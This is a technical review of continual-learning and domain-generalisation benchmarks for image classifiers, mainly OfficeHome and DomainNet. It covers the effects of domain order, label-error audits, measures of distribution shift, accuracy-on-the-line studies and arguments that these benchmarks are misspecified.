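MoE, by contrast, learned the DomainNet domains best, at 78.5% on average, but then lost so much accuracy that it finished behind DUCT. On OfficeHome, the four best methods are within 0.6 points of one another, so the choice between them matters little for accuracy there.

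On DomainNet, Kong and colleagues' method and DUCT have practically the same forgetting, 4.0 and 4.1 points, and DUCT is 4.6 points more accurate. Kong and colleagues describe their 4.0 points as an order of magnitude below DUCT's worst result, 39.0, but that result comes from a different dataset, one of faked images.

Their own method stores two average feature vectors for each class in each domain. One describes the image regions that the frozen network attends to most, and the other describes the remaining context. During later training, a small network predicts the class's representation from the stored context, and the *drift* is

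δ = 1 − cos(prediction, anchor)

where the anchor is the class's representation just before the current stage. A penalty then holds the drift down, with more weight on the classes and domains that have drifted furthest.

Without this penalty, forgetting on DomainNet rises from 4.1 to 14.5 points, but final accuracy falls by only 3.6 points, from 61.8% to 58.2%. The formula above gives an average best accuracy of about 70% without the penalty and 65% with it. The penalty therefore makes the model learn each domain less well, but raises final accuracy because the model keeps more of what it learned.

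Forgetting is also more sensitive to tuning than accuracy is. The researchers tried twelve combinations of two settings on DomainNet. Accuracy ranged from 58.3% to 61.8%, and forgetting ranged from 4.1 to 12.8 points. They chose the combination that was best on both measures. They write that they used the validation images only for early stopping, so they may have chosen the combination using the test images, which would be a form of oracle selection.

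### The effect of domain order

Geng, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Language as an Anchor*, tested six orders of DomainNet's domains, each starting with a different domain. Their method, LAVA, trains a separate prompt for each domain, like S-Prompts, but tries to connect the domains through language. For each image, it computes the similarity to one learned anchor vector per class. It trains these similarities to match the similarities between CLIP's text vector for the correct class's name and its text vectors for all the class names. It also lets an image draw on class features learned in earlier domains.

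When the real domain came first, LAVA's final average accuracy was 73.8%, only 0.46 points above PINA, the previous best method. When quickdraw came first, the lead was 4.93 points. Testing only one of these orders could therefore make the improvement look either negligible or large.

Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to PINA's reliance on the first domain. Features learned from doodles probably work less well on photographs and paintings than features learned from those images work on doodles, so PINA does worse when it starts with quickdraw. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first domain, though, because the researchers also shuffled the other five. The real-first order continues with quickdraw and ends with clipart, while the quickdraw-first order continues with infograph and ends with real.

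LAVA (Language-Anchored Visual Alignment) beats S-Prompts by 6.3 points on DomainNet, but most of the gain must come from parts of the method other than language, such as the reuse of features from earlier domains. Removing the penalty that matches image similarities to text similarities lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, and replacing the class-name vectors with random ones lowers it by 0.8. However, Gowda and colleagues report that aligning an ordinary image network with class descriptions consistently helps retention, so language may matter more for networks without CLIP's pretraining.

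Domain order affects some kinds of methods more than others. Across Li and colleagues' five DomainNet orders, the final accuracy of S-iPrompt stays between 57.8% and 58.1%, as expected when each domain has its own frozen prompt. L2P, which keeps updating a shared pool of prompts, ranges from 42.3% to 47.6%. Order can also change how methods compare. iCaRL and S-iPrompt are nearly equal in the alphabetical order (58.2% and 58.1%), but iCaRL is 3.7 points behind in the order that starts with painting.

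None of these five orders starts with quickdraw. This matters because DCE trains its prompt only on the first domain and then freezes it, so it might also do worse after starting with quickdraw's doodles. DCE's accuracy varies little over the five orders tested, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but it might vary more over all 720 possible orders.

Average incremental accuracies from different domain orders are not comparable, because the average includes the earlier stages, which test easier or harder images depending on which domains come first. SimpleCIL's class averages do not depend on domain order, and its final DomainNet accuracy is 40.6% in every order. But its average incremental accuracy is 51.0% when the real domain comes first and 34.2% when infograph does. DCE's final accuracies for the same two orders differ by only 0.2 points, but its average incremental accuracies are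 70.3% and 55.0%.

### When each domain brings new classes

All the scores so far measure accuracy on domains the model has trained on. In Yan and colleagues' setting, Domain Generalizable Continual Learning, each task introduces new classes in only one domain. This tests whether methods that retain knowledge can also transfer it to another domain.

The researchers compared ten existing methods, none of which stores images, using a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet with labels. They ran each method three times with random task sequences. In-domain accuracy is the accuracy on the domain used to train a task's classes, and out-domain accuracy is the accuracy on the other domains. The last column shows the accuracy on the worst of those other domains for each task.

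| Method | OfficeHome, in-domain (%) | OfficeHome, out-domain (%) | DomainNet, in-domain (%) | DomainNet, out-domain (%) | DomainNet, worst domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 94.1 | 70.9 | 67.8 | 30.6 | 2.2 |
| SLCA | 91.3 | 73.6 | 66.8 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| S-Prompts | 86.8 | 52.6 | 47.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| L2P | 84.6 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 26.2 | 4.4 |
| CODA-Prompt | 82.0 | 70.2 | 57.2 | 26.9 | 4.7 |
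| HiDe-PreT | 76.0 | 73.5 | 24.5 | 26.5 | 12.6 |
| ICON | 69.9 | 69.2 | 28.6 | 30.3 | 13.4 |

On DomainNet, the methods with high in-domain accuracy lose about half or more of that accuracy in other domains. RanPAC loses 55%, SLCA 49% and S-Prompts 87%. The losses are smaller on OfficeHome, where RanPAC loses a quarter of its accuracy and SLCA a fifth. This may be because OfficeHome has no domains as unusual as DomainNet's doodles and infographics.

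The methods' rankings also change between in-domain and out-domain accuracy. On OfficeHome, S-Prompts is third of the ten methods in-domain but last out-domain, while HiDe-PreT rises from eighth to second. On DomainNet, ICON rises from eighth to third. However, SLCA and RanPAC take the top two places on DomainNet by both measures, so high in-domain accuracy does not always come with a low out-domain ranking. ICON and HiDe-PreT are no less accurate out-domain than in-domain on DomainNet, but their in-domain accuracy is already low, at under 30%.

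The way S-Prompts chooses a prompt likely explains its collapse. If it learned alarm clocks from clip art and is tested on a photograph of one, the photograph resembles the stored features of a task with photographs, so the method probably picks that task's prompt, which was trained on other classes. Keeping domains separate protects each one in ordinary domain-incremental learning, but it lowers accuracy when every domain comes with different classes.

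Averaged over all domains, SLCA has the highest accuracy on both datasets, with 78.5% on OfficeHome and 43.3% on DomainNet. It fine-tunes the whole network at a very low learning rate and then corrects the last layer using stored feature statistics. L2P is fourth on OfficeHome, with 74.1%, and fifth on DomainNet, with 33.8%. Yan and colleagues conclude that simple methods transfer better and that L2P has almost the highest overall accuracy, but the claim about L2P is an overstatement on these two datasets.

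The researchers also find much lower accuracy in their setting than in ordinary class-incremental tests. Part of that drop could come from having fewer training images, since each task uses images from only one domain. The gap between in-domain and out-domain accuracy is better evidence of a failure to transfer, because both figures come from the same trained model.

Their remedy, DoT, creates artificial features for combinations of class and domain the model has never seen. It relies on the observation that a transformer's middle layers mostly reflect an image's style and its last layer mostly its class. DoT stores statistics of both kinds of feature, trains a small module to combine the class features of one task with the style features of another, and retrains the last layer on the combined features. With L2P, it raises out-domain accuracy by 3.7 points on OfficeHome and 4.4 on DomainNet.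 With SLCA, the gains are only 1.6 and 0.6 points, and the DomainNet gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

These tests did not include replay or weight merging, so they don't show how well either transfers. Their "unseen" domains also appear in the model's other tasks. Agrawal and colleagues come closer to testing one method, MIRA, for both retention and ordinary domain generalisation. After learning the DomainNet domains in sequence, MIRA scores 69.2% with 4.1 points of forgetting. In leave-one-domain-out testing, it scores 61.2% on the unseen domain, eight points lower even though it trains on all the source domains at once. CLIP without any fine-tuning scores 57.5% in the same test.

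### Why sequence scores differ between papers

Final accuracy on DomainNet varies widely for the same method:

| Final accuracy (%) | Li and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Geng and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 45.2 | – | 58.9 | 48.6 |
| S-Prompts or S-iPrompt | 57.9 | – | 67.5 | 50.8 |
| CODA-Prompt | 45.1 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 49.1 |
| DUCT | 18.0 | 66.4 | – | – |

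Pretraining probably explains much of this. Geng and colleagues run every method on CLIP, and their scores for the three prompt methods are the highest in the table. Agrawal and colleagues also start MIRA from CLIP, but they copied their baseline scores from earlier papers. MIRA beats the best of those baselines by almost 15 points on DomainNet. But S-Prompts scores nearly 17 points more in Geng and colleagues' experiments than in Agrawal and colleagues' table, so MIRA's lead may come more from CLIP than from its stored adapters.

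The gap of 48 points for DUCT is harder to explain. Li and colleagues say that DUCT cannot cope with imbalanced classes, but Kong and colleagues also kept the natural imbalance in their training data. Li and colleagues test on ten images per class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Kong and colleagues use an 8:1:1 split, so common classes count for more, which should raise scores because most methods do better on those classes. But this would hardly account for 48 points. An unsuitable setting or a faulty implementation in one of the papers seems more likely.

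The choice of DomainNet release matters less. Li and colleagues use the cleaned one. Even if a model misclassified every image that the cleaning removed, testing on the original release would lower its average accuracy over the six domains by only about two points, though that is still more than many of the differences between leading methods.

The experiments also differ in whether methods may store images. Geng and colleagues forbid it, while Li and colleagues allow it for two methods, which they mark in their tables. On DN4IL, the 100-class version of DomainNet, Agrawal and colleagues compare MIRA, which stores no images, with baselines that store 200. MIRA scores 78.4% and the best baseline 44.5%. The stored images give the baselines an advantage, but they probably started from much weaker networks than MIRA did, which would matter far more than 200 images.

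Another problem with forgetting scores is that papers calculate them differently. Geng and colleagues compare each domain's accuracy just after learning it with its average accuracy over all later stages, rather than its final accuracy. For the invented OfficeHome sequence used earlier, this gives a score of 7.0 points instead of the standard 6.7. The difference can be larger when accuracy drops sharply and then recovers.

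A method with separate prompts for each domain usually has to guess which domain an image comes from. A score obtained by giving the method the correct domain would belong in a separate table. On DomainNet, Geng and colleagues compared four ways of guessing, which were right 84.0% to 86.5% of the time. LAVA's accuracy over all test images was 74.7% with the worst way of guessing and only 75.1% with the best. On a set of artificially corrupted photographs, raising the share of correct guesses from 74.0% to 95.9% increased classification accuracy only from 75.0% to 77.6%. A wrong guess therefore often does little harm, perhaps because a prompt trained on one style still works for a similar one.

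## Audits of the images, labels and kinds of shift

Every score on these benchmarks depends on the quality of the images and labels. If a picture of an air purifier has the label "fan", a model that correctly recognises the air purifier is marked wrong. A drop in accuracy on an unseen domain is also hard to interpret without knowing what changed between the domains. Some researchers have therefore inspected the images and labels, and others have tried to measure the shift between domains.

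### Wrong labels

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* provides the most direct evidence on labels. Its alignment score measures how close an image's CLIP embedding is to the embedding of its class name. The researchers divided the low scores into intervals, aimed to sample 100 images from each interval in each dataset, and counted the wrong labels.

| Alignment score | Wrong labels, OfficeHome (%) | Wrong labels, DomainNet (%) |
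|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 100 | 65 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 45 | 35 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 28 | 33 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 12 | 11 |

They then discarded every image that scored below 0.15, which removed 0.92% of OfficeHome and 7.64% of DomainNet. The paper lists all these images as mislabelled, but by its own count only 33% to 65% of the discarded DomainNet images had wrong labels, depending on how many fell into each interval. These make up 2.5% to 5.0% of the dataset. For OfficeHome, the same calculation gives 0.3% to 0.9% of the dataset. The other discarded images had correct labels but were difficult for CLIP, so removing them makes the test easier for CLIP-based methods.

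There are also label errors above the cut-off. The published accuracies on the well-aligned, poorly aligned and full test sets imply that about a fifth of DomainNet and 6% of OfficeHome scored between 0.15 and 0.21. If 11% of those labels are wrong in DomainNet and 12% in OfficeHome, the total label error rate is roughly 5% to 7% for DomainNet and 1% to 2% for OfficeHome. These totals exclude any errors among the better-aligned images, which the audit did not sample.

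These estimates are rough. Eleven errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true error rate from 6% to 19%. In OfficeHome, only about 143 images scored below 0.15, so the three lowest samples can't all have contained 100 images, and the figure of 100% may be based on only a handful of images.

The audit used the cleaned release of DomainNet, so these errors remained after both the cleaning and the original check, which required two annotators to agree on each image. The doodles were not checked this way, and their labels are rarely strictly wrong, since each is the word the player had to draw, but the drawing may be unrecognisable.

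Some labels are debatable rather than wrong. The researchers used VisDiff, which uses a language model to describe how two sets of images differ, to compare well-aligned and poorly aligned images of the same class. In OfficeHome, it associated poorly aligned fans with air purifiers, notebooks with textbooks, and bottles in the Art domain with earrings that have a bottle and cork. OfficeHome also has separate classes for computers and monitors, but many pictures of a computer also show a monitor.

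Image size also varies. Chen and Seghouane list the smallest and largest image in each OfficeHome domain. The smallest in Clipart is 18 by 4 pixels, too small for any model to recognise an object reliably. The largest Real-World photograph is 6,000 by 6,500 pixels, so the domains may differ in resolution as well as style.

### Class names written in the picture

Images with high alignment scores, above 0.4, often contained text related to the label. The paper's examples include an eraser from DomainNet and a clipboard from OfficeHome. CLIP is good at reading text in images, so it can classify such a picture without recognising the object. Printed words also look much the same in clip art and photographs, so a model that reads them avoids the change of style that the benchmark is meant to test.

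The researchers also removed these images, which made up only 0.15% of OfficeHome and 0.03% of DomainNet (about 23 and 176 images) and so can change a score by at most 0.15 points. But the filter probably missed many others. An infographic with the class name in its title may score well below 0.4 because it shows so much else. Recognising written class names could therefore explain part of CLIP's advantage on infographics over networks pretrained on ImageNet, whose training did little to encourage this ability.

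### Duplicates and the cleaned release

None of these audits counts near-duplicates within or across domains. Peng and colleagues describe a check for irrelevant images but not for repeated ones. They searched for each class name combined with different styles, so the same picture could have appeared under both "clipart" and "sketch". If 1% of the test images had a copy in the source domains, and a model classified all of them correctly instead of half, its score would rise by half a percentage point.

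*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* reports that accuracy on an OfficeHome test image correlates strongly with the image's similarity to the nearest source image. This is some indirect evidence of near-copies between the source and test images, but ordinary resemblance between two pictures of the same kind of object would also produce the correlation.

It is also unclear what the cleaning of DomainNet removed, since neither TensorFlow's catalogue nor the Dassl instructions on GitHub explains it. The cleaning removed more paintings than any other type of image and no doodles, which could result from removing either duplicates or irrelevant search results. A copy on Hugging Face has 409,832 training images and 176,743 test images, the same total as the cleaned release.

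### How label errors limit a score

Let *e* be the share of test images with a wrong label, and *a* a model's accuracy on the correctly labelled ones. Let *m* be the share of wrongly labelled images for which the model happens to give the wrong label. Its measured accuracy is then

(1 − e)a + em

A model that always recognises the object has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, so it scores 1 − e. With the estimates above, this ceiling is 98% to 99% on OfficeHome and 93% to 95% on DomainNet. The best reported scores are about 89% and 64%, so wrong labels are not yet the main limit on accuracy.

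They matter more for comparisons between methods. The measured gap between two models is

(1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(m₁ − m₂)

If the wrong labels are random, *m* is close to zero for both models. The gap then shrinks slightly, for example from 2 points to 1.9 when *e* is 5%, and the ranking stays the same. But some errors probably follow a pattern. If searches for "fan" return air purifiers in several styles, a model can learn from the source domains to label air purifiers as fans, and so gain points on the unseen domain. In the worst case, wrong labels can reverse any ranking in which the gap is smaller than *e*.

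Many published gaps are that small. On DomainNet, CLIPood scores 63.6% and a combination of two older methods scores 62.4%. If 5% of labels are wrong, those errors could explain the whole gap only if CLIPood matched the wrong labels 24 percentage points more often than the combination did, which is unlikely for two similar models. A difference of six percentage points would be enough to explain SHED's 0.3-point lead over CLIPCEIL.

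On OfficeHome, Chen and Seghouane retrained ERM and twelve other existing methods under one protocol. ERM scored 67.1%, and six of the others scored within half a point of it. Their own method, CPCNet, scored 2.2 points higher than ERM. That gap is larger than the estimated share of wrong labels, so label errors alone are unlikely to explain it.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of images X and labels Y factors as P(Y | X)P(X). *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X), the distribution of images. *Concept shift* is a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of labels for a given image. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) define a measure of each in *NICO++*.

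They measure covariate shift as half the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. This equals the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the two disagree on training images and how often they disagree on test images. They measure concept shift as how often the labelling rules of the training and test domains disagree. This rate can differ between training and test images, so they report both the lower and the higher figure. All these values lie between 0 and 1.

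| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, lower | Concept shift, higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift, which makes the task hard, and a small concept shift, which keeps it solvable. NICO++, their own dataset of photographs sorted by background and conditions, does best by this standard.

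The concept shift values are hard to take literally, however. A value of 0.505 would mean that the labelling rules of different OfficeHome domains disagree on half of the images, although an alarm clock has the same label in all of them. The problem is probably the estimation method. Zhang and colleagues did not know the true labelling rules, so they substituted two networks, one trained on the source domains and the other on the test domains. They used five random classes and two domains for each network, which in OfficeHome is only about 600 images. When a network trained on clip art misclassifies a photograph, the method counts this as a different labelling rule, even if the network just failed to generalise.

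One of their own theorems provides a check. It states that

test error ≥ higher concept shift − covariate shift − training error

For OfficeHome, the first two terms give 0.505 − 0.238 = 0.267, so a model with no training error could be at most 73% accurate on the unseen domains. SHED reaches 87.7% with all 65 classes, which should be harder than five. To be consistent with the theorem, SHED would have to misclassify about one in seven of its training images. That is unlikely after fine-tuning, so at least one of the two estimates is probably wrong for such models.

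### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the labelling rule never changes and describes two kinds of shift in features that don't determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane. *Diversity shift* comes from features that occur only in the training data or only in the test data, as when only the test images have pencil strokes. *Correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels in each, as when most cows are on grass in training and on beaches in testing.

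Let p(z) and q(z) be the probability densities of such features in training and testing, S the set of values that occur in only one environment, and T the set that occurs in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over S

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over T, where the sum is over all labels *y*

Both lie between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues estimate them by training a network to classify images by environment, then comparing the distributions of the features it learns.

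| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | style | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| DomainNet | style | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |
| PACS | style | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| ImageNet-R | style | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| NICO (the predecessor of NICO++) | background | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | link between colour and label | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |

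OfficeHome, DomainNet and PACS have mostly diversity shift, and ranking them by it gives the same order as ranking them by covariate shift. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) also lists OfficeHome and PACS as diversity-shift datasets, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction between diversity and correlation shift. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, yet it has more correlation shift than diversity shift, so a change of style doesn't always register as diversity shift.

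The exact values are also unreliable. On PACS, some estimates with a different network exceeded 1, the maximum the definition allows, and one reached 2.68. The correlation shift on PACS stayed below 0.02 with all four networks. *Explore and Exploit the Diverse Knowledge in Model Zoo for Domain Generalization* (2023) computes both shifts from the features of a chosen pretrained network, so its values for a dataset depend on the network.

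A correlation shift of 0.00 does not prove that misleading cues are absent. The network is trained only to tell the domains apart, so if style is enough for that, it may learn little about backgrounds. The estimate also counts a feature value towards correlation shift only where both densities exceed 5 × 10⁻⁴. The network produces eight features per image, and even a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions peaks at about 6 × 10⁻⁴. Much of the data could therefore count towards neither kind of shift.

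### Why a style benchmark can miss misleading cues

Comparisons of training methods support the same distinction. On Colored MNIST, where the colour cue reverses at test time, IRM scored 60.2% and ERM 29.9% in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, who chose the models using labelled test images. On OfficeHome, the two methods scored 63.0% and 63.3%. An OfficeHome score would give no hint that IRM copes much better with the reversed colour cue. (IRM's advantage largely disappeared on more realistic data. It was 1.2 points ahead of ERM on NICO, within the error bars, and 1.8 points behind on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces.)

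Ye and colleagues also report that no method did better than ERM on both kinds of dataset. This is weaker evidence, because they count any difference larger than ERM's standard error as a win or a loss. On OfficeHome, the standard error was only 0.2 points.

OfficeHome tests reliance on background to some extent. Product images have no background, so a model that recognises computers partly by the desk loses that cue when Product is the unseen domain. But losing a cue is less harmful than having one that points to the wrong class. Ye and colleagues deliberately created misleading cues in their version of NICO. Nearly all the training images show animals in forests or on grass, and vehicles on snow or beaches, while 90% of the test images swap these backgrounds. A model that relies on the background would get most of those test images wrong.

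OfficeHome and DomainNet have no such reversal, and their labels cover only class and style, so researchers would have to annotate the backgrounds to build one. A model can therefore do well on both datasets while relying heavily on backgrounds, as long as each kind of object tends to appear in similar surroundings across styles.

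## Studies across many models: does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unseen domains?

Another way to look for misleading cues is to compare many models. If a cue helps on familiar images but points to the wrong class in a new domain, the models that rely on it most should do well on the familiar images and badly in the new domain. The comparison uses each model's *source accuracy*, measured on new images from the domains it trained on, and its *unseen accuracy*, measured on the unseen domain.

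Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used a simple design:

1. Train many models on the same source data, varying the architecture, the settings, the training length and the number of images.
2. Measure each model's source accuracy and unseen accuracy.
3. Plot one point per model and fit a line.

The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on unseen data against its accuracy on familiar data. On many pairs of datasets the points fell close to a rising line, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. The table gives some of the results, with R² as the share of the variation in accuracy on unseen data that the line accounts for.

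| Source data | Unseen data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | a new test set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | a new test set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

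Larger models, longer training and more images from the same source changed accuracy on both familiar and unseen data, but the results stayed on the same line. Miller and colleagues did not test OfficeHome or DomainNet, and most of their shifts are milder than a change from photographs to doodles.

The lines are straightest on a *probit* scale, which replaces each accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a gain of one percentage point is a larger step on this scale near 100% than near 50%.

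Miller and colleagues also show how such a line can arise. In their theoretical model, the images of two classes form two round clouds of points in *d* dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. The probit accuracies of every linear classifier then lie near a line with slope α/γ, and the deviations shrink like 1/√d. The proof requires the classifier to be chosen without information about the direction of the shift. Pretraining can supply that information, so a model that saw sketches in pretraining could lie above the line when sketches are the unseen domain.

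### Better models and more robust models

A model can do well on an unseen domain because it is good at the task in general or because it copes unusually well with the shift. Its height above the line, often called *effective robustness*, separates the two. Suppose that the line for some pair of domains is

Φ⁻¹(unseen accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − 0.7

and that three invented models have these accuracies:

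| Model | Source (%) | Unseen (%) | Drop (points) | Unseen accuracy on the line (%) | Height above the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 56 | 24 | 56 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 72 | 18 | 72 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 62 | 18 | 56 | 6 |

B is the best choice for anyone who needs a classifier for the unseen domain, but its accuracy there is what the line predicts for a model with 90% source accuracy. C is more robust, because its unseen accuracy is six points higher than the line predicts from its source accuracy. Both models drop by 18 points, so the drop alone doesn't show which is more robust.

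A leave-one-domain-out score measures only accuracy on the unseen domain. If a new method raises that score by two points on OfficeHome, it may have moved the network along the line relating source accuracy to unseen accuracy, as longer training would, or moved it above the line. To tell which, researchers would also have to report source accuracy and fit the line to a range of ordinary models.

### The plots for OfficeHome and DomainNet

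Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) included both datasets in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. For each dataset they trained on a single domain and tested on each of the others, which gives 12 pairs of domains on OfficeHome and 30 on DomainNet. This differs from leave-one-domain-out testing, which trains on all domains but one.

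Accuracy on the unseen domain clearly rose with accuracy on the source domain in all 12 OfficeHome pairs of training and test domains, and in almost all the DomainNet pairs. One exception is training on infographics and testing on doodles, where accuracy on doodles stayed near zero regardless of source accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reprints that plot as an example of a shift so severe that nothing transfers.

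Results differed on other datasets. On SVIRO, a set of simulated car interiors, networks with nearly the same source accuracy had very different unseen accuracies. On TerraIncognita, the wildlife dataset, either no network transferred or source and unseen accuracy showed no clear relationship. Averaged over ten groups of datasets, the rank correlation between source and unseen accuracy was only about 0.49.

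Wenzel and colleagues never saw accuracy on unseen domains fall systematically as source accuracy rose, so they advise practitioners to concentrate on source accuracy. They found that accuracy on additional domains was one better predictor. For example, the average accuracy of an Art-trained network on Product and Real-World predicts its accuracy on Clipart better than its accuracy on new Art images does. Measuring that average requires labelled images from two more domains, which could be used for training instead.

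Some secondary measures correlate with unseen accuracy in opposite directions on the two datasets. A network is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Networks that were better calibrated on further domains tended to have higher unseen accuracy on OfficeHome but lower unseen accuracy on DomainNet.

In the study, a ViT-B transformer and a ResNet-50 both classified 87.6% of new images from the source domains correctly, averaged over all the datasets. On unseen domains, the transformer classified 61.6% of images correctly and the ResNet-50 59.4%. The transformer had more pretraining data, so the 2.2-point difference can't be attributed to its architecture.

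Even when accuracy on source and unseen domains follows a clear line across models, the line is a poor guide to small differences. If models scatter around it with a standard deviation of one point, and a point of source accuracy corresponds to about a point of unseen accuracy, a model that is half a point better on source images has only a 64% chance of being better on the unseen domain. Many of the leading methods on OfficeHome differ by less than half a point.

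The line also can't predict accuracy on an unseen domain until someone has fitted it, which requires labelled images from that domain, as Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Researchers have proposed ways to predict accuracy without such labels, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests ten of them on 29 shifted datasets. These methods work on artificially corrupted images but perform poorly on natural shifts.

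### Inverse correlations

Miller and colleagues found exceptions too. The clearest is Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in tissue images and the unseen domain is a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the source data scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the unseen hospital.

Teney and colleagues studied the same dataset more closely, using ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten new seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher source accuracy had lower accuracy on unseen domains. The range of source accuracies was narrow, so they also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These covered a wider range and showed the downward trend clearly.

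When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes, the falling trends disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical band, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset. Pooling different networks can therefore hide a trade-off that exists within each one. The OfficeHome and DomainNet plots also pool architectures and settings, so they don't rule out such trade-offs, though they show no sign of any.

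Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, none of them OfficeHome or DomainNet. One was Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the usual backgrounds of two kinds of bird are swapped at test time. Another was a set of yearbook portraits from different periods, described in the appendix to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. On the portraits, the correlation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off only among the most accurate models. Such a trade-off would be easy to miss in a plot of thousands of networks, but it affects the models that rank highest on leaderboards.

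### The argument that benchmarks are misspecified

If misleading cues were common in these benchmarks, accuracy on the line should be rare. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude that most of the benchmarks lack the shifts that would expose such cues. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if a model can use every cue in the training data and still do well on the unseen domain.

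Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the study, gives the example of a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A test in which most patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube would not reveal the problem.

The condition for exposing a cue appears in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024). The link between the cue and the label has to reverse in the unseen domain, or become weak enough relative to the noise. A simplified example shows why a slight weakening is not enough. Suppose that one model goes only by an object's shape and is right 80% of the time in every domain. A second model goes by the background on a random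 half of the images and by shape on the rest. In the source domains the background points to the right class 90% of the time, so the second model has a source accuracy of 85%. Its unseen accuracy depends on how reliable the background is there:

| Background points to the right class in the unseen domain (%) | Unseen accuracy, shape only (%) | Unseen accuracy, shape and background (%) |
|---|---|---|
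| 85 | 80 | 82.5 |
| 60 | 80 | 70 |
| 10 | 80 | 45 |

In the first row, the background has become less reliable, but the model that uses it is still more accurate in both domains, so using the background raises the benchmark score. Higher source accuracy goes with lower unseen accuracy only in the other two rows.

Whether a test domain exposes a cue also depends on the source domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that accuracy on the worst domain came much closer to the median when Colored MNIST included a second domain with a reversed colour cue.

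Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts that includes the satellite and hospital data above. Most of the datasets showed accuracy on the line, and the researchers judged only a few well specified. But they did find misleading cues in CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They suggest that future benchmarks look for events, such as a pandemic, that change a cue naturally.

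By this standard, OfficeHome and most of DomainNet would be misspecified for testing reliance on misleading cues, judging from Wenzel and colleagues' plots. That agrees with the low correlation shift Ye and colleagues measured on both datasets. It would also help explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found plain ERM so hard to beat.

A rising line, however, shows only that differences in accuracy between models carry over to unseen domains. If every network relied on texture to the same extent, the whole line would be lower, but it would still rise. A large drop from photographs to sketches could therefore come from a misleading cue that all the networks share.

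The reverse inference, that a missing correlation shows a benchmark is well specified, is even weaker. The line is flat for infographics and doodles, but every network fails there, so the test can't distinguish networks that use misleading cues from those that don't.

A well-specified benchmark may not reveal differences between training methods either. In a Colored MNIST experiment from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ERM trained on 500 images was 13 points less accurate than a model that saw the digits in grey. With 2,000 images, the gap was only three points. The paper suggests that methods for removing misleading cues work best when the cue is simple and changes a lot, as colour does here, and that the shifts in DomainBed are mostly subtler.

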